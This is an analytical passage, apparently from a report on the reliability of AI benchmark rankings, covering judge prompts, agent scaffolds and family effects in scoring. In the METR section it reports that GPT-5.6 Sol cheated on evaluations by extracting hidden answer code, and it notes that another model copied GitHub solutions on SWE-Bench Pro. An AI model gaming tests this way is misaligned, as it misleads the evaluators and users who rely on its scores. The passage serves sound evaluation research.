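Snorkel-Mistral led Claude 3 Opus by 5.9 points before the correction and trailed it by 10.4 afterwards. With 805 comparisons, the gap between two win rates has a standard error of at most about 2.4 points if we treat them as independent. Both gaps are larger than chance would explain, although fitting the regression adds some uncertainty to the second. Guanaco-13B, however, fell 12 places on a change of only half a point, because many models at the bottom of the table score almost the same.

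According to Dubois and colleagues, commercial models generally rose under length control, and openly available models with preference training fell the most. They consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for long answers, since their developers may have used AlpacaEval as a target. Answer length explains the changes in the table better than the type of developer does. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat has downloadable weights, but it wrote short answers and rose. Mistral Large also rose, while two models fine-tuned from a Mistral model fell.

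Dubois and colleagues report, as evidence that the correction works, that it raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The Arena rankings also had a length bias, because they did not yet adjust for style. The higher correlation suggests that the judge had favoured length more than human voters did, but it doesn't show that the corrected win rate measures quality apart from length.

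Length-controlled win rates also remained somewhat sensitive to length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a model based on Llama 3 8B got length-controlled win rates between 23% and 29%, depending only on how long the instructions told it to make its answers. A 6-point difference can change a model's rank considerably, because five neighbouring models in the March 2024 table were within 2 points of each other.

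### Rewording the judge's prompt

The wording of a judge model's instructions can affect its verdicts, just as a question's wording can affect the model that answers it. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took published judge prompts and had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each, which human annotators then checked. In one paraphrase, the question "Is the response understandable?" became whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend".

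One judge scored GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B, Kimi-K2.5 and a Qwen model under all five wordings to test whether the wording changes rankings. The scores are averages over three sets, with 100 examples per task.

| What the judge scored | Average tau between wordings | Paraphrases with a new winner | Rank changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday dialogues, MT-Bench prompt | 1.00 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Dialogues on set topics, G-Eval prompt | 0.83 | 1 of 4 | 10 |
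| Dialogues with personas, MT-Bench prompt | 0.80 | 2 of 4 | 10 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.64 | 2 of 4 | 40 |
| Correctness of answers on SQuAD v2 | 0.18 | 3 of 4 | 43.3 |

SQuAD v2 is a reading test in which the judge compares each answer with a correct one. On this test, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and the Qwen model from first to fourth. The average tau was 0.18, which is close to no agreement. The MT-Bench prompt, which calls for a general score out of 10, gave the same order under every wording on everyday dialogues, but on dialogues with personas, two paraphrases changed which model ranked first.

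The task with the clearest right answers had the least stable ranking, which seems strange. The judges' individual scores showed the opposite pattern. Subasic and colleagues measured agreement between wordings with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Averaged over five judge models, kappa was 0.47 for correctness and 0.28 for the MT-Bench prompt.

The size of the gaps between the models could explain both results. Four capable models probably answer about the same number of reading questions correctly, so a few changed verdicts are enough to reorder them. On everyday dialogues, the gaps may have been so large that even erratic scoring didn't change the order. The stability results don't include the gaps, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the SQuAD v2 reversals are mostly swaps between models that were nearly tied.

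Subasic and colleagues reran the judges with identical prompts to see how often individual verdicts change, and found a kappa of 0.89. Their ranking results have no such baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the reordering would have happened without paraphrasing.

### Reworded prompts against plain reruns

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured this baseline on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests with a judge model. Every run used the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini, the tested model, and o3-mini, the model it was compared against. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared each pair of answers twice, once in each order. Yorke ran the judge with eight sets of instructions and repeated each set unchanged, always at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness.

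Three runs with the default instructions gave GPT-4.1 mini scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, where 50 means the two models are equal. But from one run to another, an average of 21.2% of the requests switched among win, tie and loss. These changes went in both directions about equally often, so they mostly cancelled out.

| Change to the judge's instructions | Change in score | Requests with a new outcome (%) | Excess over plain reruns (points) |
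|---|---|---|---|
| Adding that the task is coding assistance | +0.5 | 23.3 | 3.8 |
| Putting accuracy before helpfulness | −0.5 | 26.9 | 6.7 |
| Giving only the verdict, without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6 | 28.2 |

The last column subtracts the average rate at which results change when the old and new instructions are each rerun unchanged. For the accuracy instructions, that is 26.9 minus the average of 21.2 and 19.3, so about three quarters of their apparent effect was rerun noise. The effect of the coding description came mainly from the maths requests, for which it is wrong, and it had no clear effect on coding requests, for which it is accurate.

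Asking for the verdict alone lowered GPT-4.1 mini's average from 53.5 to 49.4. The model went from leading o3-mini to trailing it, but the new gap is too small to call this a clear reversal. Yorke notes that this version also drops other instructions, such as the one to write a reference answer first. Most of the outcomes that changed became ties, raising the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. Only 4% of requests switched from one winner to the other.

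Replacing the judge model with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by only 0.2 of a point but changed the outcome for 38.3% of the requests, about twice the rate for a plain rerun. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge lowered the score by 4 points. Yorke ran each of these judges only once. Both tested models come from OpenAI, so the experiment can't show whether judges favour a particular developer.

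The reruns also limit what can be concluded from small rank changes. Yorke scored the three default runs with Arena-Hard's own method, alongside the published results of 27 other models. GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th, although its answers and the judge's instructions were the same each time. Several of the models ranked near it are within about 2 points of each other, so a four-place move after a change to the judge's prompt would not be evidence that the new wording helped or hurt the model.

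## Agent benchmarks and the software around the model

In an agent benchmark, a model works on a task by taking a series of actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and the harness scores the result. A language model only produces text, so a separate program, the scaffold, carries out the actions. Many sources call both programs harnesses.

### One coding task, step by step

SWE-bench and its successor SWE-Bench Pro test whether an agent can make changes that real open-source projects once needed. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe a task in which the agent has to make vuls, a security scanner, list the applications on a Mac. A hidden test includes an application whose stored name is unreadable, and expects the scanner to use the name of the application's folder instead. A run on such a task goes roughly like this:

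1. The scaffold writes the first prompt, which contains its own instructions, the task description and a list of tools.
2. The model replies with a request, for example to search the project for code that deals with macOS.
3. The scaffold finds the request in the reply, runs the search in an isolated copy of the project and adds the output to the conversation.
4. The model reads the output and makes its next request. If a command fails, the scaffold may show the model the error or try again. If the conversation gets too long, the scaffold deletes or summarises the older parts.
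5. The run ends when the model submits its work or the time is up. The harness then runs the hidden tests on the changed code.

Scaffolds differ in which tools they give a model and whether they limit how long a command can run. Mini-swe-agent, one of those Dan and colleagues tested, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Two others, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such limit. A model can run a two-minute test directly under Pi before submitting, but has to run it in the background under mini-swe-agent.

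An agent leaderboard ranks model-scaffold pairs. In the main results for SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 scored 97.5% in mini-swe-agent and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9% in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Kimi K3 scored 96.0% in the Pi scaffold, which would have put it below Astra. These gaps are within the noise, but they show that two pairs can rank in a different order from their models.

### Large drops that leave the order unchanged

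Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. Much of their evidence shows one model's score changing with its scaffold, but even a huge change of this kind can leave the ranking the same.

The public Holistic Agent Leaderboard tests some models in several scaffolds. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold made for coding and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% and 12%. Both models scored 34 points lower in the general-purpose scaffold, so Claude led by 22 points in both.

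Showing that a change of scaffold reversed a ranking takes at least four scores, from two models that each ran in the same two scaffolds. The published SWE-Bench Pro results include only some of these. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the leaderboard's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the standard scaffold, but there are no Claude Code scores for Opus's rivals.

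Zhang and colleagues also cite a case in which MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 swapped places on SWE-Bench Pro after a search tool called WarpGrep was added. But they report that the tool raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points across models. If both models gained that much, the gap between them changed by at most 0.1 points, so they could have swapped places only if they were nearly tied. Otherwise, the comparison is probably between MiniMax with the tool and Claude without it.

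### What the public SWE-bench results show

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analysed the results that teams had submitted to the public SWE-bench leaderboards by the end of July 2026. They ran no models themselves. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, they compared the highest and lowest scores within three kinds of group:

| What stays the same | What varies | Median range (points) |
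|---|---|---|
| Model | Scaffold | 15.6 |
| Scaffold | Model | 12.0 |
| Model and scaffold | Date of submission | 5.4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks across nine scaffolds, a range of 29.8 points. The best thirty submissions lie within 8.8 points of each other, so the choice of scaffold could easily move a model across that whole range.

These ranges don't isolate the effect of the scaffold, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Teams choose their model and scaffold together, and some put far more work into the combination than others. Nine scaffolds will also usually show a wider range than two, simply because there are more scores to compare. The repeat submissions come from only five model–scaffold pairs. The most extreme pair, epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks in three submissions, probably because the team changed the scaffold between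 them.

Liu and colleagues then fitted a simple equation to the part of the data where models and scaffolds overlap enough:

score = constant + scaffold effect + model effect

If this equation were exactly right, every scaffold would rank the models in the same order, because each model's effect is the same everywhere. The equation fits very well, with an R² of 0.989, but this is weak evidence for a common order because the equation has almost as many free parameters as there are scores. It has 16 parameters (the constant, nine scaffold effects relative to the tenth, and six model effects relative to the seventh), and the data are 20 scores from 10 scaffolds and 7 models. That leaves only four degrees of freedom for testing the fit. With that many parameters, even random scores would give an average R² of 15/19, or 0.79.

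A more direct test takes two models and two scaffolds and asks whether the gap between the scaffolds depends on the model. There were nine such sets of four scores, and the gap differed significantly in six of them. For example, epam-ai-run beat a scaffold called Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to it with GPT-4o. This is a reversal between scaffolds, and it doesn't imply one between models. Here are some invented scores:

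| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 40 | 55 |
| Model Q | 35 | 30 |

Model P can do better with scaffold B, and model Q with scaffold A, even if P leads Q in both. The gap between epam-ai-run and Agentless changed by 75.5 tasks, or 15.1 points, between Claude and GPT-4o, so Claude's lead over GPT-4o was 15.1 points larger in epam-ai-run than in Agentless. Claude could still have led in both.

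The size of that change is also uncertain. The score for epam-ai-run with Claude is the average of the three submissions above, and the significance test accounts for chance in the choice of tasks but not for differences between submissions. Using only the lowest-scoring submission would reduce the change from 75.5 tasks to 10.5, and using only the highest would increase it to 126.5.

The order at the top of the leaderboard means little even without a change of scaffold. The top two submissions both solved 396 tasks, and no two adjacent submissions in the top thirty differ significantly.

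### How well scaffolds agree on the order of models

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. They used nearly 30,000 runs from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They count one model at two effort settings as two models. Their measure of agreement is

agreement = (V_model + V_model×task / n) / (V_model + V_model×task / n + V_model×scaffold + V_rest / n)

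where n is the number of tasks and each V is a variance. V_model measures the differences between models that persist across tasks and scaffolds. V_model×task measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, and V_model×scaffold does the same for scaffolds. V_rest covers everything else, including chance. A scaffold that helps every model equally adds nothing to the formula.

Agreement was lowest on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, and highest on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. The last column shows the share of model pairs whose order would reverse between two scaffolds, calculated from the agreement by assuming normally distributed scores.

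| Benchmark | Scaffolds | Agreement | 95% interval | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 2 | 0.151 | 0.004–0.577 | 45% (30–50%) |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 3 | 0.852 | 0.631–0.947 | 18% (10–28%) |

On Online-Mind2Web, the ranking of models under one scaffold would predict which of two models ranks higher under another only slightly better than a coin toss. Even on CORE-Bench Hard, about one pair of models in six would swap order when the scaffold changed. These figures are estimates from a fitted statistical model, not counts of observed swaps, and many of the implied swaps could be between models with nearly equal scores.

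The intervals are wide because there are so few scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, 13 models produced 23 model–scaffold pairs, so ten models ran in both scaffolds. That is enough to compare two rankings, but two scaffolds are a poor sample of all the scaffolds people might use. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, 13 models produced only 14 pairs, so just one model ran in both scaffolds, and the data can't show whether any two models would swap ranks when the scaffold changes.

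Adding tasks would not help much, because as n grows, the terms divided by n approach zero and the agreement approaches V_model / (V_model + V_model×scaffold). Hardy and colleagues calculate a related figure, the reliability with which a benchmark ranks models regardless of scaffold. On Online-Mind2Web it is 0.148, and an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Across the nine benchmarks it ranges from 0.148 to 0.841, while the reliability of ranking fixed model–scaffold pairs ranges from 0.935 to 0.994. A leaderboard can therefore rank pairs very reliably without reliably ranking the models themselves.

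### A different leader in each scaffold

Zhang and colleagues provide actual swapped pairs. They ran three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard in three scaffolds, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. This was a researchers' rerun. The minimal scaffold didn't compress the conversation, retry failed actions or check the model's work. The improved one compressed the conversation and retried failed actions. The full one also checked each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The scores are averages of two runs, in per cent:

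| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |

Each model ranks first in one scaffold. For example, GPT-5.4 leads GLM-5.1 by 2.5 points in the minimal scaffold but trails it by 2.0 points in the full one.

These are reversals by definition, but the leads are too small to be convincing. A score near 58% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points on a single run, and adding a second run reduces that only partly. The largest gap between two models in any column is 5 points. GLM-5.1's 13-point rise from the minimal to the full scaffold is more likely to be real.

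Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons, one for each pair of models and pair of scaffolds. Six is the maximum, because each pair of models can reverse in at most two of the three scaffold comparisons. Two models have only two possible orders, so their order must be the same in at least two of the three scaffolds. If chance alone determined the order in each scaffold, all six reversals would appear 47% of the time, so the count is about what one would expect from three equally good models.

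They also report that the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. This ratio depends heavily on the design, because they picked models with similar scores and built scaffolds that differed a lot. They don't claim it holds elsewhere, and the next experiment gives a very different figure.

### The order in SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2 in three scaffolds that developers use. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

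| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

Kimi K3 led GLM-5.3 in mini-swe-agent and OpenCode but trailed it in Pi, and Inkling was last in all three scaffolds. GLM-5.3's lead in Pi was 0.6 of a point, or four tasks, which is well within the noise. Kimi K3's leads of 1.9 and 1.3 points are not significant either if we treat the models as independent.

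A technical fault may account for three of the four tasks in GLM-5.3's lead. Pi and OpenCode gave the agents one version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, but grading used another. In some runs the agent rebuilt part of the project with its own version, and the grader then crashed and recorded a failure. In Pi, this happened to Kimi K3 five times and to GLM-5.3 twice. If all seven runs would have passed without the crash, GLM-5.3's lead would have been one task.

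The experiment is evidence against the claim that scaffolds matter more than models. The variance between scaffolds is only 0.22 times the variance between models, using Zhang and colleagues' calculation. Much of the reason for this low ratio is Inkling, which is far weaker than the other two models. The ratio is 0.8 without Inkling, so scaffold and model matter about equally. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 also solve nearly every task, which leaves little room for a better scaffold to raise their scores.

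The results still show that a scaffold can affect models differently. Moving from mini-swe-agent to Pi lowered Inkling's score by 5.8 points and raised GLM-5.3's by 0.9. The ranking stayed the same because Inkling was already well behind, but a closer rival might have passed it. Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 87.2% in mini-swe-agent, 2.7 points below Inkling. If Haiku scored the same in Pi, it would lead Inkling by 3.1 points there, but Dan and colleagues didn't test that combination.

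### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it tested Astra in two set-ups. It calls both harnesses, but this report counts them as scaffolds because they manage the model's memory.

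In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. These are Astra's scores, in per cent, at each setting for how much it reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
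| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The widely quoted 62.7% and 99.9% are the best scores in their respective columns and come from different effort settings. At the "high" setting, changing the scaffold raised the score by 45.1 points.

This very large change in score did not reverse the ranking between models. ARC Prize described both scores as the best to date, so Astra came first with either. The earlier record, reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), was 30.2%. In the table, only the order of Astra's own settings changes. "None" leads "low" by 17.7 points in the Standard harness and trails it by 1.3 in the Provider Adapter, where both scores are close to the maximum.

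Mixing scores from the two set-ups can distort the gap between models even when their order is right. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the outlet's earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%. Readers could easily repeat the mistake, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both set-ups.

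A claim about Sol comes closer to a reversal. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* criticised the official set-up for deleting the model's private reasoning after every action. The set-up also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.2%. Sol's official score was 7.8%.

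However, the new comparison also mixes two sets of games. Sol's 38.3% is for the public games, while the official scores are for games that ARC Prize holds back. The held-back games seem harder, since Sol scored 7.8% on them and 13.3% on the public games in the official set-up. If the ratio between those two scores stayed the same under the new settings, Sol would score about 22% on the held-back games and remain behind Opus. If the 5.5-point difference stayed the same instead, Sol would score about 33% and move ahead. Sol's lead over Opus is unproven without an official run under the new settings.

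OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a scaffold that deletes it could put them at a particular disadvantage. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general settings open to all users are acceptable, but that parity between companies might be a problem. The Decoder reports that the dispute was partly about whether Claude's interface already offered features that Sol's test lacked.

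Models other than OpenAI's may also benefit from a different scaffold. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the Strands scaffold. ARC Prize has published no such score for Opus, and the claim doesn't put Opus ahead of Astra, because the difference from Astra's 99.9% is negligible and the two scores come from different scaffolds.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

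The scoring rule can matter as much as the scaffold when agents cheat. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

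METR normally counts such attempts as failures. It also calculated what happens if they are left out or counted as successes:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's standard | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Success | Over 270 | – |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It cheats on three, and of the other seven it solves four and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheating attempts are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so the first rule puts the horizon below the length of these tasks and the other two put it above. Leaving out Sol's cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

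Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the 11.3 hours as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6's result and less impressive than Claude Mythos's. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview is "at least 16 hours", so Sol is below that figure under the standard rule and above it under the other two.

That still doesn't establish a reversal. The interval around Sol's 11.3 hours extends to 40 hours, so Sol might be ahead of Mythos even under the standard rule. Mythos's "at least 16 hours" is a lower bound, so Sol's 71 hours doesn't show that Sol is ahead either. A proper comparison would also apply the same rule to both models. If Mythos cheated on some tasks too, its figure would rise when METR counted those attempts as successes.

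METR does not consider any of Sol's three figures a robust measurement. It says 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. Based on other benchmark results, it judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

A rule against cheating lowers scores most for models that cheat most and not at all for models that never cheat, so it could reorder models even if they solved equally many tasks honestly. Before Dan and colleagues blocked network access on SWE-Bench Pro, one leading model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of these still counted as solved. The model lost 114 tasks, or about 16 percentage points on the original 731-task benchmark.

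## Testing for family effects and choosing which comparisons to report

Two unchanged models can swap places for four reasons. They may be about equally good, so sampling noise decides their order. The new configuration may push all scores towards a floor or a ceiling, which shrinks the gaps until noise can reverse them. The leaderboard may have combined the same test scores with new weights. Or the new configuration may shift one model family's scores more than another's, even between models of equal ability. Only the last is a family effect, and a single score per model is rarely enough to identify it.

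### What each cause looks like in the scores

A change in how the tests are weighted is the easiest cause to check, because nobody has to rerun a model. If the scores on each test are public, anyone can compute the averages with both sets of weights. If two models swap places in this calculation, the weights caused the swap.

The other three causes take more data to separate. In this invented example, models P1–P3 belong to one family and models Q1–Q3 belong to another. The last three columns show the results a second configuration might produce under each cause.

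| Model | Configuration 1 | Configuration 2, noise only | Configuration 2, compression | Configuration 2, family shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 70 | 68.5 | 34.0 | 60 |
| Q1 | 68 | 69.5 | 33.6 | 64 |
| P2 | 60 | 61.0 | 32.0 | 50 |
| Q2 | 58 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 54 |
| P3 | 50 | 50.5 | 30.0 | 40 |
| Q3 | 48 | 48.5 | 29.6 | 44 |

With noise only, just P1 and Q1 swap places, and a second run could easily swap them back. With compression, every score moves four fifths of the way towards 25, the score expected from guessing. The expected order stays the same, but each 2-point lead shrinks to 0.4 points. If the gap between two models has a standard error of 2 points, a 0.4-point lead reverses 42% of the time.

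In the last column, the P models lose 10 points each and the Q models lose 4, so Q1, Q2 and Q3 each overtake the P model just above them. Statisticians call this difference between families an interaction between family and configuration, and here it is 6 points.

Comparing average losses can be misleading, though. In the compression column, the P models lose 28.0 points on average and the Q models lose 26.4, although the same formula produced all six scores. The P models lose more only because they started higher. Plotting each model's score under one configuration against its score under the other is safer. Both families lie on one curve under compression, but on separate curves under a family shift.

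*OLMES* reports a real example of compression in 15 base models that answered the science questions of ARC-Challenge in two formats. When the models had to choose a letter, the weakest eight scored close to chance, so their order meant little. They scored above chance in the cloze format, which hides the options, but that format compressed the scores of the strong models. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% in the cloze format. OLMo-7B-0424 scored at chance on lettered MMLU questions until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, so a low score in that format is not necessarily a family trait.

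### The data that a test of family effects needs

The families have to overlap in ability. If every P model scored near 80 and every Q model near 40, a single bent curve would fit the results as well as two separate lines.

Each family also needs several models. Suppose individual models' losses vary by about 3 points around their family's average. With three models per family, the difference between the two average losses has a standard error of 3 × √(1/3 + 1/3), or 2.4 points. The 6-point shift is then about 2.4 standard errors, below the 2.8 needed for significance with so few models. With six models per family, the standard error is 1.7 points and the same shift is clearly significant. Extra questions make each score more precise but can't replace extra models. Ten fine-tuned copies of one Llama model don't count as ten models either, because they all started from the same weights.

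Parupudi's rerun comes closer to meeting these requirements than most of the evidence. Gemma4-12b and qwen3-14b were level under the reference configuration, but their lowest scores were 28.4% and 55.9%, so no single curve fits both. The other three Gemma models had similar losses, and together these results are good evidence of a family shift. That evidence is weakened by qwen3-32b, which started level with qwen3-14b but fell much further.

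Every model also has to run under every configuration, and some combinations have to run more than once. Without repeat runs, a model's particular reaction to a scaffold can't be distinguished from random variation between runs. In the public agent results that Hardy and colleagues used, few combinations of task, model and scaffold had a second run, so they had to combine the three-way interaction and the run-to-run noise in one term.

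The smallest design that Zhang and colleagues accept has two models in two scaffolds, with the tasks, the grading and the stopping rules kept the same. They suggest measuring the interaction with

partial η² = SS_interaction / (SS_interaction + SS_error)

where SS is a sum of squares. Suppose model P scores 63 in one scaffold and 51 in another, and model Q scores 60 and 53. Let each score be the average of two runs, one a point above it and one a point below. P loses 12 points and Q loses 7, a difference of 5. The interaction sum of squares is 2 × 5²/4, or 12.5, the error sum of squares is 8, and partial η² is 0.61.

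Zhang and colleagues warn that partial η² tends to be too high in small grids. In this design it would average 0.2 even if there were no interaction. It also doesn't show whether the models swapped ranks. Adding 10 points to both of P's scores would leave it at 0.61, but P would then lead in both scaffolds. They therefore recommend reporting the number of reversals alongside partial η².

### Rescoring models on questions that treat families alike

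Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for family effects among hundreds of models in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* They changed which questions count towards the score but did not change the harness. They took the models' right and wrong answers from RouterEval, an existing collection, without rerunning any models. Their results therefore apply to prompts, parsers and scaffolds only by analogy.

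The study covers five benchmarks: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BIG-bench Hard, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, a test of working out what a sentence refers to. Zheng and Yang used model names to sort the models into five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi). They also recorded the account that had uploaded each model, which they treated as its owner, and divided the owners into two halves.

The first step is to control for each model's ability, which a single number can't capture because a model can be good at maths and poor at law. Zheng and Yang looked for patterns in which questions each model got right, without using the family labels, and described each model by its position on 8 to 128 of these patterns. They chose the number of patterns by how well it predicted held-out answers.

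Next they estimated whether each question favours a family beyond what ability predicts:

log-odds of a right answer = ability term + easiness of the question + family effect

If ability and easiness together predict a 60% chance of a right answer, a family effect of +0.5 raises that chance to 71%, and one of −0.5 lowers it to 48%. The gap between the effects for the most and least favoured families, here 1.0, measures the question's differential item functioning (DIF).

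Zheng and Yang then kept the half of the questions with the lowest DIF. They grouped the questions by subject and difficulty and chose within each group, so that the mix of both would stay the same. If they kept 20 questions from a group of 40, each kept question counted double. They did this three times, re-estimating ability from the kept questions each time, so that questions with strong family effects would not distort the ability term.

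Models from one half of the owners supplied the answers used to choose the questions, and models from the other half were scored on those questions. The halves then swapped roles. Without this split, a model's lucky answers could influence which questions count towards its own score.

The last step is to compare the reversals with chance. Any shorter test reorders some models, so Zheng and Yang also drew 1,000 random sets of questions, each with the same number from every group. The excess is the share of model pairs that reverse on the low-DIF questions minus the median share on the random sets.

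### What happened to the near ties

A near tie here is a pair of models whose scores on the full benchmark differ by at most one percentage point. The main analysis uses pairs with different owners and different families, and includes one model per owner and family.

| Benchmark | Near ties across families | Reversed on low-DIF questions (%) | Reversed on random questions (%) | Excess (points) | Excess within families (points) |
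|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1 | 18.5 | 28.6 | 10.5 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1 | 25.2 | 16.9 | 10.2 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7 | 16.3 | 24.4 | 10.3 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9 | 11.4 | 19.5 | 10.2 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8 | 34.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

On the first four benchmarks, 30.9% to 47.1% of cross-family near ties reversed, 16.9 to 28.6 percentage points more than on random questions. Half would reverse if the old order did not predict the new one at all, so on MMLU-Pro a lead of less than a point barely predicted the low-DIF order. The overall rankings barely changed. Tau between the full and low-DIF rankings was at least 0.90 on every benchmark, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all cross-family pairs reversed.

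WinoGrande has no reliable excess. Its random reversals are frequent because it has only 1,267 questions, compared with 14,042 for MMLU. If two models disagree on a fifth of the questions and one leads the other by anywhere between 0 and 1 point, a random half of the questions should reverse the pair about 35% of the time on WinoGrande and 15% on MMLU. Both figures are close to what Zheng and Yang observed.

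Pairs of models within a family also reversed more often on low-DIF questions than on random questions, by about 10 points on the first four benchmarks. A family effect can't cause this increase, so part of the main result comes from some other difference between low-DIF questions and the rest. The part specific to pairs from different families is 6.7 to 18.0 points.

Even that part depends on how well the first step removed the effect of ability. When Zheng and Yang replaced their ability estimate with a more direct one, the excess fell from 16.9 to 7.5 points on BIG-bench Hard and from 24.4 to 9.2 on MMLU, but stayed large on MMLU-Pro, at 23.1 points. They did not repeat the within-family comparison with this estimate, so it is unclear how much of the remaining excess is specific to family.

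They also tried to pair each low-DIF question with a left-out question that tests nearly the same abilities. When they set a strict limit on how much the abilities could differ, the pairs covered less than 0.3% of the scoring weight on each of MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-bench Hard. The two kinds of question may therefore test somewhat different abilities, and families that differ in those abilities would swap places even if the questions were fair.

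No model family gained on every benchmark under low-DIF scoring. The same Gemma models rose by an average of 2.0 points on MMLU and fell by 0.5 on HellaSwag. The excess on the first four benchmarks remained when Zheng and Yang left out any one family. The excess therefore can't come from a single developer whose models do well on every benchmark for the wrong reasons.

The ranking on low-DIF questions isn't necessarily the right one, either. A model that leads by 0.4 points on a full test might lead by 3.0 on one half of the questions and trail by 2.2 on the other. When Zheng and Yang replaced the low-DIF MMLU questions with the closest matches among the questions they had left out, 43.0% of near ties reversed, slightly more than the 40.7% on the low-DIF questions. They say that low DIF is no reason to delete the other questions.

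The family effects on individual questions look real, because estimates from the two halves of the owners agree more than expected by chance on all five benchmarks. This includes WinoGrande, where family had no excess effect on the order of near ties. When two language models labelled 250 pairs of questions by content, no type of question explained the effects.

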